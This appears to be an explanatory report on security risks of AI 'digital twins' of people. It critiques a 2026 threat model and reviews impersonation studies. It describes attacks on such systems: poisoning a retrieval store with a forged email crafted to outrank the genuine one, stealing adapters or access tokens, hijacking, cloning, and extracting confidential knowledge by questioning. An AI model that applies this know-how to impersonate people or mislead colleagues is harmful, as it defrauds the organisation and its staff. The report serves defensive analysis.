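# Security risks of AI digital twins built by fine-tuning, retrieval or tool orchestration

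## What a personal digital twin is and three ways to build one

A personal digital twin is an AI system built to answer, write or act as one specific person, living or dead, called its subject. Twins usually run on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) lists commercial "griefbots" that imitate a dead relative, and a proposed twin that would predict which treatment patients would want when they can no longer decide for themselves. In 2023, a social media influencer with over 1.8 million followers began selling conversations by the minute with a twin trained on 2,000 hours of her content (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025, *Towards the "Digital Me"*). At work, a twin can answer colleagues' questions while its subject is away.

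A personal digital twin combines private documents, a recognisable writing style and sometimes the authority to send mail or approve payments, which an attacker would otherwise have to gather one at a time. Where these things sit depends on how the twin is built. The builder can train a model on the subject's writing, keep the subject's documents in a searchable store beside a general model, or connect an unmodified model to the subject's accounts. A common claim in computer security is that each method has its own characteristic risk: theft of the trained model, false documents planted in the store, or theft of the credentials that open the accounts.

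### Twins, machines, deepfakes and assistants

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) traces it to planning work at NASA around 2010, where it meant a simulation detailed enough to mirror the life of a particular vehicle in flight. The National Academies' own definition requires, among other things, that data from the physical object keep updating the model and that the model inform decisions about the object. For example, readings from an aircraft engine correct the model of that engine, and engineers use the model to decide when to service it.

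Few twins of people would meet this standard. A builder typically collects an archive of messages once, and the twin is not updated when its subject changes jobs or opinions. A prototype by Coll and colleagues comes closer, as it keeps logging its subject's conversations and adds heart rate, stress and sleep data from a wristband. But AI researchers now normally use the term more loosely. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, describes twins as "virtual replicas of specific individuals" and does not require live data.

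A deepfake is a piece of content, whereas a twin is a system that can keep producing content. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deepfake is image, audio or video content that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic (European Commission, 2026). A twin that only writes text therefore produces no deepfakes in the legal sense. A twin with its subject's cloned voice or face may well do so, and the Commission's guidelines expressly include "digital replicas of real persons" among the persons a deepfake can show. A deepfake video needs no model of what its victim knows, since a human operator can supply the words.

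Digital twins are harder to distinguish from AI assistants. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) separate "personalized" agents, which are tools customised for a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user. They class as personalised OpenClaw, agent software that acts on its user's behalf and adapts to the user's preferences. By this distinction, an assistant that knows its user likes aisle seats and short emails is not a twin. It comes closer to being one when it answers a colleague in the user's name and manner. Gelfand, Kropotov and colleagues, who study security threats at the company TrendAI, distinguish workplace assistants from employees' twins by knowledge, voice and access. An assistant works from company knowledge, responds as a helper and has the access that goes with a role. An employee's twin works from that employee's knowledge, responds as the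 employee and has access on the employee's behalf.

An assistant and a digital twin often consist of the same parts, so an attack on an assistant can show what would happen to a twin with the same store of notes or connected accounts. It shows little about whether colleagues would believe a message from the twin, because the assistant was not built to impersonate anyone.

### The dispute over the word "twin"

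Annoni and colleagues object to the word "twin" because they think it suggests more likeness than such systems have. In their view, this harms vulnerable people, such as a grieving family who takes a griefbot for a surviving part of the dead person. They accept that "twin" implies only strong similarity, since biological twins are two separate people, but they distinguish three meanings of similarity.

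On the behaviourist reading, a system is a twin if people who know the subject cannot reliably tell its messages from the subject's own. On the representational reading, the system must also draw on the knowledge, memories and experiences that made the subject who they are, and behave as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. For example, a model trained only on the philosopher Derek Parfit's writings might produce new arguments in his style but would lack his passion for photography. The phenomenal reading also requires some conscious experience resembling the subject's.

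Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems fail on every reading. Their case is strong on the representational reading, because even a large archive of messages records a tiny part of a life, and much of what drives a decision is never written down. On the phenomenal reading, they rely on the view that language models are almost certainly not conscious. Their behaviourist verdict has the weakest support, because it rests mainly on one experiment from 2024. In it, Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings, put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and the model, and found that experts and readers of a philosophy blog could mostly tell the answers apart. Newer results are less clear. In a small study by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends and coworkers picked the real person over the twin in 13 of 20 rounds, which is compatible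 with guessing.

Another objection Annoni and colleagues make to the behaviourist claim is that people change, so it is unclear which version of the subject a twin should match. Better models will not remove this objection.

Cristina Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp dislike the word "twin" for the opposite reason. They point out that a twin is a closely related but distinct individual, while these systems aim to simulate the person themselves. They prefer "AI SIM", short for simulated mind. In reply, Annoni and colleagues welcome the criticism of "twin" but object that "AI SIM" doesn't specify which aspects of a mind are simulated, and that it also risks suggesting more psychological likeness than the technology can deliver. One alternative they consider is "role-playing system".

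Much of this dispute does not have to be settled to assess the security risks. A fraudster only needs messages that colleagues will accept, so passing the behaviourist test is enough. Some attacks do not require even that, because software with permission to send mail from a manager's account can send it in any style. If "twin" names what the builder is trying to make, using the word does not imply that the builder succeeded.

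### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that continues text. In training, software gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to improve the prediction. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them.

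The prompt is everything the model receives when it answers, including instructions, background documents and the conversation so far. Reading a prompt does not change the model's weights. If a chatbot seems to remember last week's conversation, other software has stored a note of it and added that note to today's prompt. An assistant's memory consists of such notes, which it writes about its user and reads again in later sessions.

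Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. For a twin, the data are the subject's own writing and records. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on people's message histories. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply the subject actually sent. Training on thousands of such examples adjusts the model's weights so that its replies become more like the subject's.

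Retraining the full model can also damage it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrained a full model on one volunteer's private messages, and its performance dropped substantially. They therefore trained an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves when the two are loaded together but leaves the original weights unchanged. An adapter is cheap to make, and Shi and colleagues put the computing cost of an effective impersonation at under five dollars.

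### How retrieval finds the right document

A builder can give a model relevant documents when they are needed, without training it. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It depends on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector store is a database that holds the embeddings, usually with the texts they came from, and finds those closest to a query.

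Suppose a finance director at a pump manufacturer has a twin with three texts in its store. Somebody in the accounts department asks the twin about a supplier: "Can we pay Norvik early this month?" In this example, the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the procedure.

| Stored text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
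|---|---|---|
| Email: "Norvik gets paid at 30 days. Early only if they offer 2% off." | (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.97 |
| Memo: "Payments above €50,000 need the chief executive's signature as well as mine." | (0.3, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.80 |
| Message: "Lunch on Thursday? The Thai place again." | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.15 |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For a question q and a document d the formula is

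cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. For the email, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.96. The question has length 1 and the email about 0.99, so the similarity is 0.96 / (1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.97. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

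The software then copies the best-matching email into the prompt, along with the question from accounts and an instruction to answer as the finance director. A general model that has never been trained on her correspondence can then reply that Norvik has to wait the usual 30 days unless it offers a discount.

Retrieving only the top text can leave out relevant information. If Norvik's invoice is for €60,000, the rule about the second signature is also relevant, but it wasn't retrieved. Real systems therefore retrieve more text. Guo and colleagues retrieved up to five texts and discarded any with a similarity below 0.35. That threshold would admit both the email and the memo and exclude the lunch message. Wellyanto and colleagues retrieved the 50 closest segments of old messages for every reply, and these made up about four fifths of the prompt.

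Retrieval can also use criteria other than closeness of meaning. The prototype by Coll and colleagues scores each memory for relevance, recency and importance, puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them with equal weight. Recency depends on when the memory was created and, slightly more, on when the system last used it. A language model assigns the importance score, from 0 to 10. Scoring memories this way can let a recent, important email displace an older one that fits the question better.

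### Tool calls and tokens

Tool calls let the model trigger actions as well as write text. The builder lists the available services in the prompt, and the model can write a request in a fixed format instead of an ordinary answer. A request to send an email, for example, might contain the name of a mail service, a recipient and the text to send. Conventional software reads the request and carries it out.

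This software must prove to the mail service that it may use the account. It does so with a token, a digital credential that lets software use an account without the password, within the limits set for that token. A token may allow software only to read a calendar, for example, or it may allow software to send mail as the account's owner.

### One finance director, three twins

Suppose the pump company has the finance director's consent, her memos on spending requests and six years of her sent mail. It could build her twin in any of three ways. Whichever it chooses, it must decide where in the system to put the facts she knows, her style, her judgement and her authority to act.

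In the fine-tuned build, engineers turn her mail into training examples that pair each incoming thread with her actual reply. They train an adapter on these and run it with an openly available base model on the company's server. The weights now encode her style, including her curt openings and her habit of answering a request with a question. They also encode facts, but unevenly. The twin will probably get Norvik's payment terms right, because she has repeated them two hundred times. It may misstate a figure she mentioned once or fail to recall it, and it then tends to fill the gap with something plausible for finance directors in general. The twin learns her judgement as a tendency, so it usually refuses early payment, as she usually did, but nobody can open the adapter and find the rule. Fine-tuning gives the twin no authority to release a payment, although it can write "approved, go ahead"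 and a colleague may obey.

In the retrieval build, the company leaves the model as it is and loads the mail and memos into a vector store. The finance director's facts stay in documents that a person can read, correct and delete. Her style has to be supplied through the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues, whose twin represented the lead author, added a description of his writing habits, the results of a 120-question personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography to the retrieved messages. In Coll and colleagues' twin, the model instead drafts an answer from the retrieved memories, then rewrites it after receiving up to 50 earlier dialogues between the subject and the person it is answering. To reproduce the finance director's judgement, a general model tries to apply records of her past decisions to the new case. The twin has authority only to read. It cannot send or pay anything, but anyone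 allowed to question it can learn things from her correspondence that they could not otherwise open.

The third way to build a twin is tool orchestration. The company writes instructions, picks a general model and connects it to her mail, her calendar and the accounting system, without training the model on her data. Gelfand and colleagues describe the core of such a twin as "prompt graphs", in which the result of one prompt feeds the next. Facts remain in the live systems, and the twin fetches them by tool call when it needs them, so it can use an invoice that arrived this morning. Its style comes from the instructions and perhaps a few sample emails. Its judgement comes from written rules (pay Norvik at 30 days; above €50,000, ask the chief executive), and the general model handles whatever the rules don't cover. Its authority is set by its access tokens, so it can make payments if one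 of them allows it.

| Build | Facts | Style | Judgement | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | In the weights, incomplete and hard to inspect | In the weights | In the weights, as tendencies | None, though people may act on what the twin writes |
| Retrieval | In the documents of the vector store | In retrieved samples and a description in the prompt | In records of past decisions, applied by a general model | A right to read the store |
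| Tool orchestration | In the live mail, calendar and accounts | In written instructions and a few samples | In written rules, applied by a general model | In the tokens, up to the limits they carry |

Experiments broadly support the first two columns. Guo and colleagues asked seven acquaintances of their volunteer to rank answers by how plausibly they came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and retrieval contributed more on questions about opinions and preferences. Asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned twin replied briefly and in the right tone that it liked mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval twin named *The Lord of the Rings*, but its wording sounded less like the person. Shi and colleagues found something similar when they added retrieved summaries of the subject's past to a fine-tuned model. Its average rating for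 seeming human rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on a seven-point scale in conversations about personal matters, but did not rise in those on general topics.

The evidence is limited. One study had a single volunteer, and the improvement in the other was less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Neither tested the kind of judgement a finance director exercises, where a wrong answer costs money, and none of these twins had any authority to act. The last two columns are therefore based on how the systems work rather than on trials like these.

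Real products rarely use only one of the methods in the table. According to Gelfand and colleagues, most employee twins now in production use retrieval or tool orchestration, fine-tuned ones remain relatively uncommon, and combinations are frequent. Combining methods can improve a twin. In the rankings by the volunteer's acquaintances, a twin with both an adapter and retrieval beat the one with only the adapter in 61% of direct comparisons. A well-funded version of the finance director's twin might use an adapter for her voice, a vector store for her files and a token for her mailbox, and its owner would have to protect all three.

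### What an attacker can break

An attacker can damage a twin's confidentiality, its integrity or its owner's control over it. Information security textbooks usually list availability, meaning whether a system works when people need it, instead of control. This report lists control because a twin that takes instructions from a stranger while colleagues still trust it is a more serious problem than one that is out of order for a day.

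Confidentiality fails when someone learns information they should not have. For example, an attacker might download the finance director's vector store or question her twin until its answers reveal her salary negotiations.

Integrity fails when the material behind the twin is no longer what its owner put there. The usual method is poisoning, which means putting false or malicious content into training data, a vector store or a memory to change later behaviour. In the retrieval example, one forged email may be enough. Suppose somebody gets an email into the store in which the finance director agrees to pay Norvik in advance and to a new bank account, and words it so that its embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). Its similarity to the question from accounts is then 0.995, so it replaces the genuine email, at 0.97, as the top result. Forged emails among the training examples could also mislead a fine-tuned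 twin, and a forged message in the finance director's live inbox could mislead a twin that uses tools.

When control fails, somebody other than the owner decides what the twin does. What the owner can do afterwards depends on whether the twin was hijacked or copied. Hijacking is taking control of a running twin, for instance with a stolen token or a stolen login to its server. It can do great harm in an hour, but it ends when the company revokes the access. Copying is obtaining the files that make up the twin, and revoking access does not undo it. Gelfand and colleagues also treat seizing an existing twin and creating an unauthorised one as separate attacks.

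A stolen copy's usefulness depends on which files the thief has. The thief can run the finance director's adapter on their own computer with any copy of the same base model, and it will write in her style for as long as the thief keeps it. Her vector store normally includes the letters themselves. The tool-using twin's instructions reveal the rules she applies, including the amount above which she asks for a second signature. A copy can send mail from her account only if it comes with a valid token, which the company can cancel.

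One attack can also lead to the other. A thief who steals the token for her mailbox has hijacked the account. If the thief downloads six years of correspondence before the company closes the mailbox, they can still use it to train a new twin afterward.

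## A security company's 2026 threat model for employee twins

Gelfand and colleagues argue that the main risk of "employee digital twins", meaning twins of a company's own staff, depends on how the twins are built. Trend Micro, the security company behind the TrendAI name, published their study on 26 March 2026. The study is a threat model, an attempt to work out in advance who might attack a system, how, and what they would gain.

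The four researchers knew of no publicly documented compromise of an employee's twin when they wrote. They pointed instead to companies already using many of a twin's parts, and to criminals supplementing phishing emails with deepfakes and AI-assisted identity fraud. Their employer sells defences against the attacks they describe, and the study ends by recommending four of the company's products. The company benefits if the threat looks large, so the reasoning needs checking.

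No compromise of an employee's twin appears to have become public between March and early December 2026, although criminals and spies continued to impersonate employees by other means. In November, *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Star Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia, had used data and identities stolen from one US organisation to break into another. *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (Markovic, 2026) lists staff directories among the stolen material. The group used stolen records, not a twin, to pose as a real employee.

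### A main risk for each build

| Build | Main risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Theft of the model | A thief can export the weights and run them elsewhere |
| Retrieval | Poisoning | False or altered embeddings change the twin's behaviour |
| Tool orchestration | Theft of tokens | Stolen credentials allow immediate impersonation |

Gelfand and colleagues also describe three routes of attack. Attackers may hijack a twin by using a stolen login or API key (a credential that lets one program call another), taking over a legitimate user's session, or breaking in through a supplier. They may poison a twin by forging meeting transcripts or planting files in the store. The third route is unauthorised cloning, which the researchers call "shadow creation". Somebody copies an existing twin, restores one from a backup, or builds a new one from a person's public statements.

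These routes threaten more of the builds than the table suggests. The researchers think hijacking and cloning threaten all three, and they note that poisoned training data changes a fine-tuned model's weights. They consider only tool orchestration less open to poisoning, because its behaviour comes from external tools rather than learning. That is doubtful, because a forged email in the finance director's live inbox can also mislead her tool-using twin, which may be able to pay the invoice. The table is therefore a judgement about each build's worst risk, and the researchers offer no incidents or tests to support the ranking.

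The table also leaves out the simplest attack, which is to ask the twin questions. In one scenario from the study, a senior engineer's twin holds five years of experience with a company's production systems. Someone asks it about known authentication problems and how the engineer usually resolves them, and the twin answers because it is meant to answer colleagues. The researchers stress that the attacker has not breached any system, though an attacker would still need permission to question the twin. They include "Twin Knowledge Extraction" among six techniques they want to add to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but not among their three routes. For a retrieval twin full of confidential mail, such a leak may well be more likely than poisoning, since it requires no forgery. To limit it, the researchers advise companies to restrict who may question each twin, keep salary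 negotiations and merger talks out of the data, and log every query.

### Four layers of identity

The study also divides a twin into four layers, each with its own danger.

| Layer | Contents | Danger | Maturity in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Expertise, code, procedures | Theft of know-how | Deployed |
| Personality | Style and mannerisms | Deceiving colleagues in the employee's voice | Deployed |
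| Mindset | Patterns of decision | Manipulated business decisions | Emerging |
| Trust | Relationships and informal authority | Getting around approval procedures | Theoretical |

The mindset layer would draw on decision logs, meeting recordings and records of when an employee escalates a problem. The trust layer would draw on signs of informal authority, such as who replies to the employee quickly and whose comments tend to end a discussion. An attacker could use the trust layer to identify the colleagues most likely to obey an urgent request without checking.

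Gelfand and colleagues call mindset the most dangerous layer. In their example, an attacker asks a chief financial officer's twin for the largest unplanned purchase the company could make without board approval. The answer would help the attacker decide how large a false invoice to send. But a twin can answer that question without modeling how the officer thinks. The finance director's retrieval twin could answer a similar question from her memo about payments above €50,000.

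The study is inconsistent about how much of this exists. In one passage, most current twins work with knowledge, personality and mindset, but in the conclusion, mindset and trust are "design objectives" that nobody has yet deployed. Either way, the attacks that worry the researchers most depend on the least developed parts of a twin. The researchers also go beyond the evidence in expecting a stolen twin to be "indistinguishable from original". *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reported a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.

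### Twins already at work

Viven, a start-up that the study cites as an early example, makes twins that answer colleagues' questions while an employee is away. Each twin learns from the employee's emails, meeting notes, recordings and chats, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Viven raises $35M to create digital twins* (2025). The software is meant to determine what information it may share with each colleague, and employees can see what each colleague has asked their twin.

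It is unclear which build Viven uses. The company told reporters that it creates a customised language model for each employee, which sounds like fine-tuning, but Gelfand and colleagues describe its approach as retrieval. According to their table, the main risk would be model theft with fine-tuning and poisoning with retrieval, so a customer would need to ask Viven which it uses.

Josh Bersin's *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025), an enthusiastic customer's account, gives an idea of how much such a twin can hold. Bersin's advisory firm of about 45 people had tested Viven for six months. His own twin draws on 15 years of email, and a colleague could ask the finance chief's twin for the accounts receivable. The software also displays each person's key relationships and an organisation chart, which provides part of the trust layer but falls far short of ranking colleagues by how readily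 they comply.

IgniteTech's MyPersonas is designed for sharing expertise. HRTechCube's launch announcement, *IgniteTech Redefines Human-AI Collaboration with MyPersonas for Jive AI*, describes "digital clones" of industry experts that can chat in over 160 languages and use voice and video.

WethosAI sells simulations that let customers rehearse decisions. Its founder, Stuart McClure, trained his own twin from a psychological profile, background he chose to share and feedback on its answers. The company opened the twin to the public in September 2026. According to its press release, *WethosAI Opens Stuart McClure’s Twin to the Public* (IT Business Net, 2026), a security team can simulate an attacker who poses as the chief executive and emails the controller, or head of accounting, late on a Friday to ask for an urgent transfer. Modelled versions of the staff respond, and the team looks for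 where the checks fail. WethosAI reserves the word "Twin" for models that people help to make, but it also models specific people from "lawfully available information" and material its customers approve. A fraudster who clones somebody from public data would work in much the same way.

Some companies build their own twins. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, gave an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal messages so that it could help him draft, then let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it (The Straits Times, *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double*, 2026). The label is also spreading to ordinary assistants. The "twins" in Hedgeweek's *Millennium rolls out personal AI ‘twins’ to more than 7,000 employees* are personalised assistants at an investment firm, and the description doesn't imply that they imitate anyone.

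Users cannot rely on a twin to identify itself correctly. When the technology reporter Caroline Nihill tried one trained on her published articles, it insisted that it was Nihill herself, but later identified itself as her AI persona. *Should everyone have an AI teammate* (Nihill, 2025) describes no attack behind these inconsistent answers.

### Twins of people who have left

A twin can keep running after its subject leaves the company. Staff may forget to switch it off, keep it on purpose for continuity, or find that too many other systems depend on it. Gelfand and colleagues call such a twin a "digital ghost". Some vendors treat continuity as a selling point. Viven, for example, offers to preserve what departing employees know.

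The researchers give the example of a former chief financial officer. An ordinary bot that still has the officer's permissions might approve invoices below the old limit of $10,000. The officer's twin, they argue, could persuade the controller to approve a $500,000 "emergency" payment, because it can draw on how the two used to communicate and make a request sound urgent.

This would work only if the controller did not know that the chief financial officer had left, or believed the twin anyway. The twin would also need a working channel to the controller and someone to direct it. The persuasion relies on the trust layer, which the study classes as theoretical. The attack is more plausible at a large company with many offices, or against a supplier who has not heard about the departure.

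A former employee's twin can also do harm in more ordinary ways. It may quote payment terms that changed in the spring, or reveal files to colleagues whose access nobody has reviewed since the employee left. The researchers sensibly recommend connecting HR's list of departing employees to the twin platform, so that each twin stops on its subject's last day. A company that wants to keep the knowledge can leave the documents searchable after the twin is switched off.

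Stopping the twin assumes that the company has the right to do so. In what Gelfand and colleagues call the traditional view, a twin is work product, so the company owns it and deletes it when the employee leaves. Josh Bersin leans towards this view, though he notes that he is not an intellectual property lawyer. In the emerging view, a twin encodes the style and professional judgement a person has built up over a career, and the employee only lends it to the company, so they could withdraw it or take a copy when they leave. Some twins may belong to the employee before the job starts. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) reports on the prospect of candidates sending twins to first interviews.

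Each view creates a security risk. If departing employees may take copies, the company's confidential material goes with them. If the company keeps everything, it can continue using a person's manner and reputation after that person has lost any say in it. How the twin was built affects whether the two sides could split it. In a retrieval build, the company could keep the invoices and the departing employee could take the description of her style. An adapter mixes the two in the same weights, so nobody can hand over one without the other.

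In comparing the two views, the researchers also wrongly rule out privacy rights if the company owns the twin. Data protection law gives people rights over information about them whoever owns the file, and the researchers write elsewhere that the European Union's rights to erasure and portability probably apply to data in twins.

### Whether a company can reset a hijacked twin

Gelfand and colleagues argue that hijacking a twin is worse than stealing a password, because a company can reset a password but the loss of an employee digital twin "is permanent". Yet most of the hijacking methods they list involve stealing credentials. If an attacker controls the finance director's twin with a stolen API key, the company can cancel the key, end open sessions and take the twin offline. The researchers' own table of recommended responses likewise includes suspending a suspect twin and forcing new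 credentials.

A copy of the twin remains useful to an attacker because the finance director cannot change her writing style or attitude to risk as she would a password, but it becomes outdated as suppliers, prices and colleagues change. An attacker who hijacks the twin also keeps any information obtained from it, but so does someone who reads a stolen mailbox.

Revoking a hijacker's access does not remove any false documents they may have planted in the vector store. If the hijacker could write to the store, the company would have to compare it with a clean backup before colleagues trust the twin again.

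The study's proposed alarms have a similar problem. One fires when somebody questions a twin within five minutes of its subject swiping a badge at a different location. The study rates this signal critical on the grounds that a twin "cannot be in two places at once". But software can hold many conversations at once, and people use a workplace twin precisely when its subject is somewhere else.

If the finance director swipes her badge six times in an eight-hour day, at well-spaced intervals, the five minutes before and after each swipe add up to one hour. If colleagues at another site also ask her twin 40 questions, spread evenly over the day, about five innocent questions would set off the alarm each day for this one employee. A better rule would compare the swipe with a login to her own account, since she cannot be in two places at once. The alarm for questions outside the subject's normal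 hours has the same weakness, because Josh Bersin recommends twins partly so that a colleague with an urgent question need not wake the expert.

Other alarms make more sense. Activity after an employee's leaving date is easy to detect and rarely legitimate, unless the company has chosen to keep the twin. An alarm for unusually large exports, such as ten times the daily average, can catch copying before it becomes irreversible. But an adapter is a small file, so a threshold based on volume could miss its export.

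### Precedents without a twin

The study's main precedent comes from an August 2025 report in which Anthropic described North Korean workers using its Claude models to invent convincing employees and get jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Gelfand and colleagues contrast this with a future in which attackers steal a real employee's twin. The attackers would be trusted immediately instead of having to build trust over months, and they could target executives instead of being confined to technical jobs.

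The invented employees were not digital twins of real people. The fraud has also spread beyond technical jobs without the use of twins. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) describes false identities and "laptop farms", where accomplices host the computers that remote workers appear to use.

Their other case, which also involved no twin, is a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong finance department joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts.

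Gelfand and colleagues reasonably point out that a stolen twin could answer follow-up questions and work on several victims at once. Deepfake fraudsters must research the company, risk exposure when someone asks a detailed question, and usually need a person to play the part. The Arup fraud shows that trained staff may obey a convincing superior, which matters for twins too, but also that criminals can steal $25 million without first finding a company that has a twin and breaking into it. Calling the real officer back on a known number would help against either fraud.

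### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The researchers expected "full" twins to "emerge" within about six months, by late September 2026. Trend Micro's *Employee Digital Twin Attack Surfaces* (2026), a one-page summary of the study, defines a full twin as one with all four layers and a lasting memory. By that definition the forecast seems to have failed, though "emerge" could cover a prototype. None of the products described above clearly has a working trust layer, and some vendors now promise restraint. WethosAI leaves authority with people, as does the approach in IT Business Net's *ESW Publishes Guidance on Executive AI Digital Twins* (2026), a November press release about twins that supply a leader's criteria while a person makes every decision. The researchers also predicted that the four layers would remain partly theoretical, which has been true so far but is hard to reconcile with their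 forecast of complete twins within six months.

The company expects attackers to target twins within 12 to 18 months (between March and September 2027). As of December 2026, it is too early to judge this forecast. The company reasons that crime has progressed from phishing to account compromise to deepfakes, and that theft of twins comes next. But criminals have added new methods without abandoning the old ones, and Star Blizzard, for example, was still phishing.

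The study's boldest forecast is that by the end of 2027 the compromise of twins "will surpass credential theft". The study does not specify a measure, but Trend Micro's summary adds "in severity". The forecast looks very unlikely if it refers to the number of cases, because almost every organisation has passwords to steal and few have twins. Nobody can yet compare the average losses, because there are no documented thefts of employee twins. The two categories also overlap. The study's main risk for tool-using twins is stolen tokens, like those taken from the AI company Context.ai in 2026. Tokens are credentials, so stealing them from a twin would count as both twin compromise and credential theft.

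Trend Micro (2024) had already put "malicious digital twins" in the headline of a December 2024 warning about scams and phishing in 2025 and beyond. Fifteen months later, its researchers still described criminals training a model on a victim's leaked data as a possibility and cited no case of it. The lack of a cited case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the victim of a fraudulent email rarely learns what software wrote it.

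## Tests of how well a twin passes for its person

Who a thief can deceive with a copy of the finance director's twin depends on how closely it resembles her. A poor likeness may fool a new supplier who has only seen her name on invoices, but only a good one will fool her deputy, who has read her emails every day for six years. Likeness also limits how long the deception can last, because each reply is another chance to make a mistake and the stolen copy goes out of date over the following months. The TrendAI researchers expected a stolen twin to be indistinguishable from the original. Several research groups have measured how closely twins resemble the people they imitate.

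### The Personal Imitation Game

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Wellyanto and colleagues adapted it to test whether a machine could pass for a particular person. Their Personal Imitation Game has three players who know each other. The interrogator chats with the other two under aliases. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other is an impersonator, who pretends to be the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator must say which is the target.

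The players discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They could not ask unrelated personal questions, such as what somebody gave you for your last birthday, because the answer would immediately distinguish the person from the twin.

The researchers first ran the game with people only. Ten groups of three, mostly students who knew each other well, played three rounds each. The interrogators picked the right person in 17 of the 30 rounds, and guessing would give about 15. People who knew each other well did not clearly do better than chance at recognising one another by text under these rules, and many did not realise it, since interrogators who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average.

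The machine impersonator was a twin of the lead author. He gathered 434,085 messages from his conversations with 2,949 people on six services between 2013 and 2024. After each new message in the game, software searched this archive again, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a reply from the retrieval prompt described earlier. Each reply cost about four cents. The software paused and then "typed" at 40 words per minute so that its speed would not reveal that it was a machine.

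Twenty of the author's friends then played in pairs, without knowing that a machine was involved. In the first round, the twin took the author's place, one friend tried to impersonate him, and the other friend judged. Seven of the 10 judges chose the twin over the human impersonator. After an all-human round that maintained the deception, each friend chatted with the real author and the twin together, and 13 of the 20 picked the author. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six friends said they had suspected it.

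### What 10 or 20 rounds can show

Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Ten coin tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time, and 20 tosses split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about 26% of the time. To meet the usual standard of a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, the judges would have had to agree in at least 9 of the first 10 rounds or 15 of the last 20.

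This does not mean that the twin was as convincing as its subject, because the 95% confidence interval for the head-to-head rounds runs from 43% to 82%. The author's friends may have been unable to tell the two apart, or they may be able to pick him out four times in five. If their true success rate were 65%, an experiment with 20 rounds would have only about a one in four chance of detecting the difference from guessing, and it would take about 85 rounds to raise that chance to 80%. The result does make it unlikely that friends almost always recognise the real person, which matters because a fraudster who can write to many people does not need to fool all of them.

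The order of the rounds also makes the two results hard to compare. By the time the friends chatted with the twin and the real author side by side, they had already read the twin's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round imitating the author. The author also had to answer two chats at once, while each copy of the twin answered one.

The friends' comments are more informative than the totals. Several thought the imitation was overdone. The twin used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same "Yo bruh", and used one of the author's favourite phrases too early in the conversation. It also ignored an insult that the author would have answered. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The twin had seen the same exchange but did not mention the city.

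Wellyanto and colleagues argue that a twin would pass more easily in everyday use, because people normally assume that others are who they say they are, whereas these judges knew that one of the two players was lying. That is plausible for casual messages, but a payment request is harder for an impostor, because an accounts clerk can telephone or ask any personal question, including the kind the game prohibited.

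### Fine-tuning against prompting

Shi and colleagues compared different ways of building an impersonator. In their experiment, 114 judges held three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or an AI system imitating that person. The systems imitated twelve people in total. After each chat, the judge decided whether the partner had been the human or the AI.

Some of the systems were large commercial models from 2024, whose prompts included 15 to 38 messages from the subject's chats. The others used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, with an adapter trained on the subject's messages. Most systems also had a memory module, which summarised the subject's past conversations and supplied whatever seemed relevant.

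| System | How it learned the subject's style | Memory module | Chats in which judges thought it was the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Sample in the prompt | Yes | 5.4% |
| o1 | Sample in the prompt | Yes | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sample in the prompt | Yes | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter, 500 examples | Yes | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapter, 4,000 examples | Yes | 35.1% |
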